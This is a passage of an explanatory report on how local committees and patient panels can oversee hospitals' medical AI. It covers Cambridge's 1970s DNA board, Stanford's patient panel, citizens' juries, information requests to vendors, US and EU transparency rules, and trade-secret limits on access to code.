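Enforcing most of these clauses takes little knowledge of biology. An official can check whether a manual exists, whether staff have been trained and whether the illness reports arrived. The rules on host strains and antibiotic resistance require a biologist, but the NIH had already defined the EK2 standard and certified the strains that met it. The fine was only about $1,000 a day in today's money, so closure was the more serious threat.

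A later law on the post of health commissioner then accidentally cancelled the ordinance, and officials did not notice at the time. McKibben, in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, reported that the ordinance had been out of force for two years when the council re-enacted it in 1980. Vellucci suspected that someone connected with the universities had tampered with it.

The council also brought back the review board that year because the Swiss company Biogen wanted to open a plant in the city for research and manufacturing. Vellucci proposed to bar private companies from P3 work but let universities continue it. A Biogen executive said the company would go elsewhere if the city did not want it.

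A manufacturer has more trade secrets to protect than a university, but McKibben's report of the decision does not mention them. A later version of the law, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), has no trade-secret clause. It requires every user, including companies, to get an annual permit. Applicants must agree in writing to "reasonable inspections of facilities and pertinent records". The city's committee decides what information it needs, and permit holders pay for the committee's staff and consultants.

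The words "reasonable" and "pertinent" leave a company room to argue over a confidential process, but it would be arguing with the body whose approval it needs for a permit. Conditions on access evidently did not drive the industry away. Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotech companies now hold permits in the city, and that the city's early rules were stricter for companies than for universities.

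### How far the comparison holds

The Cambridge board could work from the NIH's existing safety guidelines. The NIH announced them on 23 June 1976, the day of the first council hearing, and the biochemist Maxine Singer described them as the product of a year and a half of intensive work. The board could ask whether they were strict enough for Cambridge and add a few rules of its own. No comparable federal rules cover how a hospital should introduce an AI scribe or where it should set a sepsis threshold, so a committee must borrow standards or write them.

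The academic scientists in Cambridge could also speak more freely than a vendor's engineers can. Harvard wanted its laboratory, but its own professors testified publicly against the laboratory. The people who know a commercial sepsis model best work for its vendor or for hospitals that license it, and confidentiality clauses may bind both groups. A committee on medical AI will probably have to pay for expert criticism, which Cambridge received for free.

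The disputed hazard in Cambridge was also physical, so an inspector could check air pressure, locked doors and mouse droppings. Someone who visits a ward can watch a sepsis alert appear but cannot see which patients the model missed. An analyst can find them only by comparing old scores with later diagnoses. Medical AI is easier to judge in one respect, because hospitals can count its errors in records they already hold, whereas the Cambridge board had to assess an accident that had never happened.

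Timing may be the biggest difference. Harvard's P3 laboratory was still months from completion when the board reported, so the moratorium had little effect on the university, although it delayed MIT. Hospital staff, however, may already depend on software by the time a committee hears about it, and switching it off could itself harm patients.

### Stanford's patient panel

Stanford Health Care, a hospital group in California, asks patients about AI tools before deciding whether to use them. Every proposed tool goes through a formal review, and a university ethics lab, HEAL-AI, carries out part of it within 30 days. HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes the lab's staff as a small team without much technical mastery of machine learning. Hospital data scientists explain the tool to the team, which then interviews eight to ten people: those proposing the tool, the staff who would use it, and patients.

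The patients belong to a standing panel. *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (Mello, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 members, while HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* lists ten volunteers who joined in autumn 2024. The lab recruited them from the hospital's existing programme for patients and families, trained them in person in the basics of AI, and pays them for their time. Some had long careers in computer science, while others were new to AI.

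The panel holds monthly focus groups of four members by video, so each member takes part only every few months. Beforehand, members receive a plain-English account of what the tool does, why its supporters want it, what is known about its performance and how it might affect patients and staff. A moderator helps them think aloud about what could go wrong. In HEAL-AI, members also give their views on questions of value, such as whether patients should give consent and how to balance missed cases against false alarms.

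The ethics team writes up the discussion and its own interviews. All panel members can suggest changes to the draft, and outside specialists in AI ethics check it for gaps. The hospital's Data Science Executive Committee then decides whether to go ahead.

It is hard to say what the panel has changed. Mello and colleagues write that after a year patients were providing "valuable, actionable insights" without slowing the reviews, and that people who have spent a lot of time in the hospital can point out problems in the routines where a tool will be used. But two of them run the lab and the other two sit on the panel. Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford's Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* quotes the health news site STAT saying that patients were reshaping decisions on alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws, but it does not name a tool that the hospital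 altered or rejected as a result.

HEAL-AI says that its assessments sometimes help the hospital say no, but again gives no example. It does publish sample reports, listed in its *Resources*, on a tool for drafting radiology reports, an ambient scribe, and a language model that predicts whether an appeal against an insurer's refusal will succeed and drafts the letter. A hospital that copies the panel should also keep a log of each recommendation from patients and what management did about it. The log would cost almost nothing and would let outsiders judge whether the panel makes a difference.

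### Citizens' juries on medical AI

A citizens' jury brings together a cross-section of the public for several days to hear witnesses, discuss a set question and make recommendations. It then disbands, unlike a standing panel.

In 2019 researchers in Manchester worked with the UK's data protection regulator to run two juries, in Manchester and Coventry, on whether AI should have to explain its decisions. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. Van der Veer and colleagues reported the results in 2021, in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. The jurors considered four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and deciding which offenders to offer rehabilitation. For each use they compared a system that explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, one that explained them partly and was as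 accurate as the expert, and one that gave no explanation but was more accurate than the expert.

The jurors generally preferred accuracy to explanations in decisions about strokes and kidneys, but valued explanations at least as much in decisions about jobs and criminal justice. Those who favoured accuracy pointed to the consequences of a wrong decision and to more efficient services, while those who favoured explanations said that people could learn from them and that staff could more easily spot and correct bias.

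This evidence is useful to a hospital committee uneasy about a "black box", because it suggests that members of the public, given time to think, may accept an unexplained stroke diagnosis if it is more often right. However, the organisers told the jurors how accurate each system was, and a hospital committee has no guarantee of a product's accuracy. Some computer scientists, notably Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, also dispute that a model must be opaque to be accurate, at least for data in tables such as test results. A committee should therefore ask whether an explainable product performs just as well before it gives up explanations.

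*A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (2026) reports interviews with 18 patients, eight health professionals and eight developers about a tool that predicts postpartum depression. The interviewees also saw a tension between accuracy and explanation, but the patients wanted a professional to interpret the result for them. That is a different kind of explanation from the one the juries considered, because a nurse can tell a patient what a high score means for her care without knowing how the model computed it.

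Australia's jury considered the wider question of when, if ever, health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Carter and colleagues described the jury in the *Medical Journal of Australia* in 2024. The organisers sent random invitations and picked 30 adults who matched the population in sex, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Over 18 days in March and April 2023, the jurors read a handbook, watched talks by four experts and questioned them online, then spent the last three days together in Sydney.

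The jurors mainly recommended a national charter and framework for medical AI under independent governance, and did not reject the technology. Nine further groups of recommendations covered areas such as bias, patients' choices, evaluation before use and open-source software. These principles are sensible, but a hospital board could not use them to decide whether to buy a particular scan reader. A local body could use a jury to set policy every few years and a quicker process, like the Stanford panel, to judge individual products.

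### Capture, tokenism and unrepresentative volunteers

Experts who brief a lay panel can steer it. Science for the People complained that Harvard had arranged the speakers for both of Cambridge's council hearings, including those who opposed the research. According to Cambridge Day's account of the review board, the supporters had the more polished argument, but the existing data also favoured them.

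Some evidence suggests that the board was not captured. It could summon critics and hire its own consultants, and it imposed the EK2 condition, which Meselson, a leading supporter of the research, considered excessive. Wald, who lost the argument, still thought the board had done its work well. But Hayes said the condition came from a University of Michigan study that had recommended using the weakened strain in laboratories of every level. The board was choosing among experts' proposals, and perhaps no lay body should aim to do more.

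Stanford's panel is more exposed because its members depend on a summary whose facts come largely from the people who built or proposed the tool and from the hospital's data scientists. If the summary leaves out a poor test result, four patients on a video call are unlikely to notice. The specialists who check the report afterwards might notice, though they look mainly for missing ethical issues. A simple safeguard would be a second summary, about a page long, by someone the panel has asked to argue against the tool.

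Token membership is a separate danger, since a panel can hear excellent evidence and still have no effect. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (2026) argues that patient involvement remains "consultative rather than consequential" unless some part of the organisation has to receive patients' views and act on them. Cambridge met this condition. The board reported to the health commissioner, the council received the report in January, and the recommendations were law by early February. The Australian jury, by contrast, was a research project, and no government had promised to adopt its proposals.

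Health care organisations give patients roles that range from commenting on AI projects to voting. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes a board of patients and community members at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Staff can present AI projects to the board, which gives its reactions and has written its own evaluation framework. In Britain, patients sit beside clinicians and scientists on the committee that oversees proposals at the AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, a consortium that develops medical AI. Two members wrote about the experience for Understanding Patient Data after the committee had been running for four years. Federally funded US health centres give patients the most power, with a majority of the seats on their boards.

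A seat on a committee does not guarantee influence. *Evaluation of the Implementation and Contribution of Patient Partners* (2026), which concerns a hospital in Quebec, cites earlier research that found five conditions for influence: a clear role, access to information, representativeness, authority to make decisions, and colleagues who are willing to listen. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement* (2025), on health chatbots, argues that researchers and technologists usually have more power than patients, unless the patients have considerable privilege of their own.

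The third objection is that volunteers differ from the patients they are supposed to represent. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026), which draws lessons from Singapore, warns that recruiting through patient advocacy groups favours people who understand health information, use technology easily and already know how to use the health system. The warning also applies to Stanford, which recruited from its own volunteer programme. Patients who never joined that programme, perhaps because they speak little English or work nights, may be the ones a faulty risk score harms most.

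Random selection helps, but a small group can still leave out a minority entirely. If a minority makes up 5% of a hospital's patients, a random group of 30 has about a one-in-five chance of including none of them. For a panel of 14, the chance is nearly one in two. Organisers can reserve places, as the Australian jury did, but only for traits they thought of beforehand. A safer approach is to use the panel to identify problems, then check the hospital's data to find out how common those problems are and whom they affect. A single member who has been wrongly labelled a drug-seeker can alert a committee to the issue without having to represent other patients.

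### Which questions need a hired expert

Lay members are well placed to decide what a hospital should use AI for and what it owes to patients. For example, they can judge whether patients should be able to refuse an AI scribe, whether it is acceptable to rank people for extra care by how much their past care cost, and who has to explain a mistake to the family. A statistician's view on these questions deserves no more weight than theirs.

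There are other questions that a committee cannot answer by discussion. Someone with training has to judge whether a vendor's accuracy figure comes from a fair test, whether the patients in that test resemble local patients, or whether a gap between two ethnic groups is larger than chance would produce. Members without that training would be guessing if they voted on these questions, but they can still insist that the expert answer in plain language and say how confident they are in the answer.

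Many decisions contain both kinds of question, most clearly the choice of alert threshold. An analyst has to work out from local records how many more cases a lower threshold would catch and how many more false alarms it would cause. Members then have to decide whether the extra cases are worth the interruptions, after asking the nurses what each interruption involves. A committee that receives only a "recommended threshold" has let the analyst or the vendor make that decision.

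An expert's independence matters as much as their skill. The Cambridge board could choose consultants but needed the city manager's approval, while the later ordinance charged the consultants' cost to the permit holders. DeepMind Health, the medical arm of a Google-owned AI company, gave its panel of outside reviewers a budget to commission their own checks. A hospital board could write a similar arrangement into its contracts, with the vendor paying a fixed sum for evaluation and the board choosing the evaluator. Small hospitals could share an evaluator, since many of them use the same few products. The evaluator should report directly to the committee so that management cannot edit the findings first.

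## The information a committee needs to ask for

The first document to request is an inventory of every AI system the hospital runs, because neither the committee nor the expert it hires can question a system they don't know about.

### Start with a list of systems

Officials can easily lose track of the AI systems their city uses. At a Philadelphia city council hearing on the city's use of AI in October 2025, chief information officer Melissa Scott said that, to her knowledge, the city did not use it in law enforcement. Billy Penn (2025), a local news site, reported that the police department later confirmed using several such systems, including facial recognition for some investigations, 125 cameras that read licence plates, and drones that steer around obstacles by themselves.

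Metro Philadelphia noted that nobody from the police testified during the three-hour session, so councillors could not question the people who ran the police systems. A hospital's chief information officer could easily overlook scan-reading software that the radiology department chose itself, so a committee should also invite the heads of radiology, nursing and billing, and send them its questions in advance.

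National surveys count the hospitals that use AI, but it is hard to find a reliable figure for how many keep a complete list of their AI tools. In surveys from 2023 and 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their electronic health record vendor and 52% used models from other companies, according to *Are hospitals actually using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review. The record vendor's product list would miss many of these tools, and purchasing records would miss any that the hospital built itself.

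Staff also use tools that nobody has approved. EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows* describes a December 2025 survey of 518 health care providers and administrators, many of whom had encountered or used such "shadow AI". Wolters Kluwer, which ran the survey, sells software to hospitals and so has an interest in the finding. A hospital can check for itself which chatbot sites people open on its network and add them to the list.

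To avoid arguments about what counts as AI, a committee can ask for a list of all software that scores, ranks, flags, drafts or decides something about a patient. Each entry should give the product's name and version, its vendor, the department that uses it, the staff member responsible for it, its purpose, the date it went live, the number of patients it affects each month and the date of its last local test. American hospitals that take federal money should already have some of this information, because a federal rule against discrimination in health care requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs.

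Some critics think such lists achieve little. Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute told the Philadelphia hearing that reports on AI tools fall far short if nobody has the power to restrict the tools. *Public Policymaking on AI* (Finn, 2025) points to Boston and New York, where mandatory public reports on surveillance technology are often late or incomplete and have not meaningfully curbed its use. A hospital board can give its list some force by telling the finance office not to pay for any system missing from it. Free tools and features bundled with the record system would need a separate rule, such as a ban on switching them on before they are listed.

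### The request, item by item

The committee can send the hospital the same request for each system on the list that affects care. The hospital may need the vendor's help with some answers.

| Ask for | Decision it supports | An evasive answer, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use: which patients, which staff and which step of care | Whether the hospital's plan matches what the vendor built and tested | "Supports clinicians across the care pathway" |
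| Exact outcome predicted, with its definition and time window | Whether the hospital needs that prediction at all | "Identifies patients at risk" |
| Training population: places, years, ages and ethnic groups | Which local patients need a separate test before use | "Millions of diverse records" |
| Test results by patient group, with the number of cases in each | Whether to limit the tool's use or test it further | One overall accuracy figure |
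| Alert threshold, who chose it and how many alerts it causes | How many staff to assign, and how many missed cases to accept | "We use the recommended setting" |
| The human who can overrule it, by job title, and how often they do | Who answers for a wrong decision | "There is always a human in the loop" |
| Known failures | Where to forbid the tool or add a second check | "No significant issues" |
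| Update policy | Whether to require notice and a new test | "We improve the product continuously" |
| Data rights: what the vendor may keep, reuse or sell | Whether to sign, and what to tell patients | "We comply with all privacy laws" |
| Full cost, including staff time, and how the vendor earns its money | Whether the benefit justifies the spending | "It comes with your record system" |
| Exit terms | Whether the hospital could stop if the tool did harm | "Our standard terms apply" |

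The question of which outcome a system predicts is easy to answer vaguely. A "readmission" score might count every return to hospital within 30 days, including planned operations, or only emergencies. The committee can ask for an example of a patient who would count and one who would not. A vague answer could hide a poor measure of the outcome that matters, as happened when past spending was used to measure medical need.

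When a vendor reports results by patient group, the committee needs the number of cases behind each percentage. Suppose a vendor reports that its tool caught 80% of cancers in Black women. If that means eight of only ten cancers, a standard margin-of-error calculation puts the true figure anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A committee can see that ten cases are too few without doing the calculation.

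A committee told that a system has a "human in the loop" needs to ask how often the human disagrees with it, because the phrase means little without that figure. Medicare, the US government's insurance programme mainly for older people, is piloting AI-assisted prior authorisation in six states under the name WISeR. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health AI from Nonalgorithmic, reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. A very low rate of disagreement would not prove that a tool was accurate, because tired staff may accept whatever it recommends.

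WISeR also shows why a committee needs to ask how a vendor is paid. Its vendors are paid partly from the savings on refused requests, so they have a financial reason to be strict. A committee would want to know this before looking at any accuracy figure.

Software updates and existing contracts can bring in AI that nobody has reviewed. Finn advises cities to limit their master service agreements, the broad contracts that let a supplier add products over time, so that new AI features must be evaluated before they are introduced. Hospitals face the same problem when a records vendor adds an AI scribe or a risk score to software they already license.

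### A sample sheet for a mammography tool

The answers for one tool should fit on a page. In the example below, the tool, the hospital and all the figures are invented. The hospital takes 20,000 screening mammograms a year, and one radiologist reads each of them. It wants the tool to pick out those that a second radiologist should also read.

| Item | Answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Picks out screening mammograms of women aged 40 to 74 for a second reading; not for women with symptoms or implants | FDA summary |
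| Exact outcome | Breast cancer that a biopsy confirms within 12 months | Vendor |
| Training population | 400,000 mammograms from five clinics in two states, 2014 to 2021; no ethnicity recorded for 38% | Vendor |
| Overall test results | 20,000 mammograms with 120 cancers; the tool flagged 2,000, including 102 of the cancers (sensitivity 85%, positive predictive value 5.1%) | Vendor; no local test yet |
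| Results by group | Dense breasts: 46 of 60 cancers (77%). Other breasts: 56 of 60 (93%). Black women: 8 of 10 | Vendor |
| Alert threshold | 70 out of 100, the vendor's default; the head of breast imaging can change it | Hospital's settings |
| Who can overrule it | The second radiologist; nobody records disagreements | Hospital |
| Known failures | More false flags on images from older scanners; no information on the cancers it missed | Vendor; incomplete |
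| Updates | At any time, without notice | Draft contract |
| Data rights | Vendor may keep images to develop other products | Draft contract |
| Cost | $90,000 a year, plus about 100 hours of radiologists' time | Draft contract; hospital's estimate |
| Exit terms | Three-year term with no right to leave early | Draft contract |

A committee can find the problems on this page without seeing the code. The tool missed 14 of 60 cancers in women with dense breasts, whose tissue makes tumours harder to see on an X-ray, but only 4 of 60 in other women. Radiologists would still read all these women's mammograms as usual, but the first radiologist may come to treat an unflagged mammogram as safe, which would hurt women with dense breasts most. The committee could ask how the hospital will guard against this.

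The figure for Black women looked respectable as a percentage, but a hospital with many Black patients would need its own test before relying on it. The definition of the outcome also has a weakness. If the tool and the radiologist both missed a cancer and nobody ordered a biopsy, the case would count as healthy unless the cancer was found within the year.

The last four rows concern the contract, which the hospital has not yet signed. A sensible committee would recommend a trial only if the vendor agreed to give notice of updates, justify or drop its claim to the images, and let the hospital end the contract if a local test went badly. It would also ask the radiologists to start recording disagreements, which costs almost nothing.

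### Source attributes under HTI-1, and their removal

American hospitals can already get some of these answers. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets federal standards for record software. Since January 2025, its HTI-1 rule has required certified record software that offers a predictive tool to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic summarises them as who built the tool and paid for it, its intended use and population, its known risks and limits, the data behind it, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. These attributes would fill roughly the first half of the sample sheet. Price, data rights and exit terms are matters for the contract.

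HTI-1 had gaps from the start. It gave the software's users access to the information, so a council still had to ask the hospital for a copy. It covered tools that the record vendor supplied, but left out many that hospitals built or bought elsewhere. A developer could also state that certain information, such as the results of tests at outside hospitals, was not available.

Earlier research suggests why a rule seemed necessary. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (2022), Lu and colleagues checked Epic's documents for 12 of its models against the items recommended by 15 reporting guidelines. The typical document contained about 39% of the items that applied to it, and information on fairness and on reliability in new settings was often missing.

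ONC at first promoted the attributes in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), which urged doctors and nurses to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing them in a new rule, HTI-5. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label in a letter responding to the proposal. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. The duty fell on developers, so removing it would not have spared the association's members any work.

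ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, with effect from 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that the rule removes the duty to support the attributes, users' right to see and change them, and developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC scaled back many of its other proposals, dropping 14 certification criteria instead of the planned 34, but it did not scale back this one.

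The main argument in the proposal to abolish the requirement was that clinicians rarely opened the documents while treating patients. Its other arguments were that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the rule against discrimination. The first point is probably true, since a nurse on a night shift has no time to read about the population a model was trained on, but it is a poor reason to abolish the requirement. The documents were most useful to the staff who buy and govern the software, as Nonalgorithmic and some commenters on the proposal argued. The FDA does not review many of the decision tools inside record systems, so its oversight cannot fully replace the requirement.

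Hospitals can still ask for the same information. Removing a certification requirement does not force a vendor to delete anything, and hospitals can use the list of 31 attributes as a contract schedule. A committee should ask its hospital to save the documents it can open now and to require updated ones with each new version. Hospitals may have to pay for these. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), commenters warned that vendors could bring back features as paid extras once certification no longer required them, and ONC does not expect vendors to pass their savings on to customers.

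The federal position could change again, because ONC is working on another rule, HTI-6, and has said it may return to AI oversight. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says that a draft could appear before the end of 2026, but that it is unclear whether it will contain new transparency requirements.

### Public summaries of medical devices

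If a tool is a medical device, the FDA's website usually has a summary of the evidence behind the agency's decision to allow it on the market, which anyone can read without asking the hospital or vendor. The most useful part for a committee is the statement of intended use, which it can compare with what the hospital plans to do. Some companies with a cleared device file a short statement instead of a summary. They must then send safety and effectiveness information to anyone within 30 days of a written request, although they can leave out trade secrets.

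The public summaries of FDA-approved AI devices often leave out basic facts about how the devices were tested. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the summaries of 130 devices. Only 17 mentioned that the company had considered performance in different demographic groups, and 59 did not give the number of patients in the test. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered 692 devices and found that 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests and about 18% reported their ages.

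*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries for 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale, and the average was 3.3. Scores rose by less than one point after the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for good practice in 2021. When a summary leaves out a test result, the committee can ask the vendor whether it did the test and what the result was, since the company may have given the FDA more than the public summary contains.

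EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most software that reads scans. The EU's device database, EUDAMED, lists products, manufacturers and certificates, but the certificates do not show how many cancers a tool missed.

Companies publish little on their own initiative. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored the public information on 14 radiology products approved for sale in Europe against a list of questions about matters such as training data, ethics and limitations. The median product scored 29%, and the best scored 61%. Scientific papers are a better source than they used to be. Researchers in the Netherlands found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 radiology products in 2020, and a follow-up in 2025 found none for about a third of 173.

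### Vendor fact sheets and the UK's transparency records

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies started by the city of San José, offers an AI FactSheet on which vendors describe a system's purpose, training and test data, performance, bias, updates, and the conditions in which it works well or badly. A hospital can adopt the form at no cost and refuse to consider bids from vendors who leave it blank.

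The form was designed for every kind of government software, from translation to traffic cameras, so a hospital would need to add the clinical definition of the outcome and the alert threshold. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has a model card for medical products that needs less adaptation. Neither form is legally binding unless the buyer makes it part of the contract.

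In the UK, public bodies write the records of the algorithms they use, following the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record has a short description for the public and a longer part on who is responsible for the tool, how staff use its output, what data it relies on and what could go wrong. One of the first records covered QCovid, which the health service used to identify people at high risk from Covid-19.

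Central government departments and many national agencies must publish records for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. The duty does not apply to councils or, in general, to the NHS trusts that run hospitals. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the government had published only 33 records by January 2025, about a year after it made them compulsory. A health scrutiny committee is therefore unlikely to find its local hospital's software among the published records, but it can ask the hospital to fill in the template used for them.

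### What the EU will ask of public hospitals

The EU's AI Act goes further for some systems that it classes as high-risk. Before a public body first uses one, it must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Private organisations that provide public services have the same duty. The assessment describes:

- how, how often and for how long the organisation will use the system;
- which groups of people it will affect and how it could harm them;
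- who will oversee it;
- what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The organisation must send the results to the national regulator. Public authorities must also register their use of the system in an EU database, most of which the public will be able to read, and include a summary of the assessment. A local committee could use the database as a partial inventory without relying on the hospital's cooperation.

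Most medical AI will not be in the EU's public database of high-risk systems. Software that reads mammograms is high-risk under the EU AI Act because it is a medical device, but systems that are high-risk for that reason alone need neither a fundamental rights impact assessment nor registration by the public authority using them. Both duties apply to a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes triaging emergency patients and helping public authorities decide who is eligible for health services. A committee could still ask a hospital to complete the same assessment for software that reads scans.

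The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Hospitals that buy a triage system on a three-year contract in 2026 will still be using it in December 2027, so they have good reason to write the assessment before they sign.

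### How to check what a vendor has written

Vendors write much of this paperwork, and they want to sell their products. Even when it fills in a template, a company can choose a favourable test, leave out an inconvenient patient group or describe a failure so mildly that nobody notices.

However, the hospital can confirm much of the sample sheet without trusting the vendor:

| Item | Independent check |
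|---|---|
| Intended use | The FDA's public records, if the tool is a device |
| Alert threshold and number of alerts | The hospital's own settings and logs |
| Human review | Records of disagreements, and a visit to watch staff use the tool |
| Test results, overall and by group | Published studies by independent researchers; local validation |
| Updates | The software's version history |
| Data rights, price and exit terms | The signed contract and invoices |
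| Training population | Very little, unless the vendor opens its records |
| Known failures | Other hospitals that use the tool, and incident reports |

The weakest entries are the training population and the failures that only the vendor has seen, so a committee should mark both as "vendor's word only" and give them less weight. Good results on local patients would reduce the concern about the training data, at least for the groups the local test included.

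Records also let outsiders check the deployer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for Medicare's files on WISeR. The files showed that the agency had sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors in the pilot's first three months, over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. Medicare had not announced this. Nonalgorithmic points out that the public learned of it only because the agency had checked its vendors and recorded what it found.

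A vendor's claim is worth having in writing even if it is unsupported, because someone may later test it. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement the company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about harmful uses of its products. A hospital has a more direct remedy if it attaches the completed sheet to the contract and has the vendor promise that the sheet is accurate. If a figure is false, the hospital can then claim a breach of contract without proving that anyone meant to deceive it.

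## Why code is withheld and which regulators can demand it

A contractual promise that the fact sheet is accurate may help the hospital win compensation, but it does not let anyone inspect the product. A committee that wants to inspect it will usually ask the hospital for the code first. Often the hospital does not have the code, and sometimes the vendor has only part of it.

### From the council to the company that owns the model

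In April 2023 Microsoft and Epic announced that they would bring OpenAI's language models into Epic's record system, and one of the first uses was drafting replies to patients' messages. The hospital, Epic, Microsoft and OpenAI all stand between a councillor and the weights of the model that writes those drafts.

| Organisation | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| City council or committee | Public papers and whatever the hospital hands over | Any contract with the companies |
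| Hospital | The contract, its own settings and prompts, usage logs and patient records | Source code and weights |
| Record vendor (Epic) | The code and prompts that connect the model to the record | The language model's weights and training data |
| Cloud company (Microsoft) | A running copy of the model, which it rents out | Knowledge of what hospital staff do with the drafts |
| Model developer (OpenAI) | The weights, the training code and the training data | Any direct dealings with the hospital |

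Each organisation normally has a contract only with the next one in the supply chain. The council can question the hospital and the hospital can press Epic, but neither has a contract with OpenAI for this product. A vendor that rents a general model sends text to it over a network and gets text back, but never receives the weights. Such a vendor may be telling the truth when it says it cannot produce them, and a subpoena would yield only the vendor's own code and prompts.

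Other products have shorter chains. Some vendors use their own computers to run open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. These vendors can show a hospital the weights, though developers rarely publish the training data. Epic built its sepsis model itself, so that chain ends with Epic, the record vendor.

A committee needs no technical help to find out how long the chain of companies is. US privacy law requires a written agreement at each step where another company handles identifiable patient records on a hospital's behalf. The hospital has its own agreement with the vendor and can ask the vendor to name the companies further along.

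### Trade secrets and licence terms

US law treats commercially valuable information as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Code and weights usually qualify, but the number of alerts on a ward is much harder to defend as a secret. The law protects the owner against theft and broken confidences, but not against a rival who works out the same method independently. The protection ends once the owner lets the information become public.

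Trade secret status does not automatically excuse a company from complying with a subpoena. Judges often order companies to show secrets to named lawyers and experts, who must keep them confidential. A council works in public and its members change at elections, so a vendor can reasonably doubt that it would keep a secret. The council can address much of that objection by using an outside examiner who signs a confidentiality agreement.

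In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets anyone, including hospital staff, reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. An analyst who believes a risk score unlawfully discriminates could take the evidence to a city official, but the Act would not protect an analyst who merely thinks the software is poor.

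Licence terms can stop a hospital from discussing even things that are not secret. Hospitals commonly agree to keep the vendor's documents confidential and not to reverse-engineer the product (work out its design by studying how it behaves). Some contracts used to stop doctors from sharing screenshots of faults. Congress restricted such gag clauses for certified record software in 2016, but the rules that followed still let developers limit what customers disclose about parts of the software that users do not see, including the code.

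### Exemptions in public-records law

A public hospital that holds a vendor's code may be able to refuse a records request for it. New York's Freedom of Information Law lets agencies withhold trade secrets, commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position, and records whose release would endanger the security of computer systems. The federal standard for withholding commercial information is lower. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that federal agencies can withhold commercial information that a company customarily keeps private and has given to the government under an assurance of privacy, even if no one shows that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

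Public ownership doesn't guarantee access to the code either. California's public records law excludes software that a state or local agency has developed, so a county hospital could refuse to release the code for a risk score its own staff wrote. In England, hospitals can withhold trade secrets or commercially damaging information, but they must first weigh the reasons for withholding it against the public interest in disclosure.

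Officials sometimes withhold documents far less sensitive than code. The National Freedom of Information Coalition (NFOIC, 2022) reviewed records laws in all 50 states and found that cities often withhold even their contracts for technology purchases. New Orleans also gave the news site The Lens incomplete and inaccurate records about its surveillance technology. The usual arguments for secrecy are weak for contracts, because a rival could hardly build a product from one.

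### The vendors' case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons not to publish their models. Cen and Alur (2024) write in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor's access has to take account of concerns such as proprietary technology, security and privacy, as well as the auditor's own limited money and expertise.

Copying is the most obvious danger. A company may spend millions of dollars on data, staff and computing to train a model, while a rival could copy the finished weights in minutes. After a leak, the company cannot make the weights secret again, and a small firm with only one product could go out of business.

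Publication can also help attackers. Someone with the weights of an image reader can calculate small changes to a scan that make the software misread it. Finding such changes takes longer for an attacker who can only submit scans and see the results. Privacy is a separate concern, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, which could include patients' details.

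The third worry is gaming. If an insurer published the exact rules its software uses to approve treatment, some clinics would word every request to fit them. This is less of a concern for a sepsis alert, because patients do not choose their blood results and gain nothing from a false alarm.

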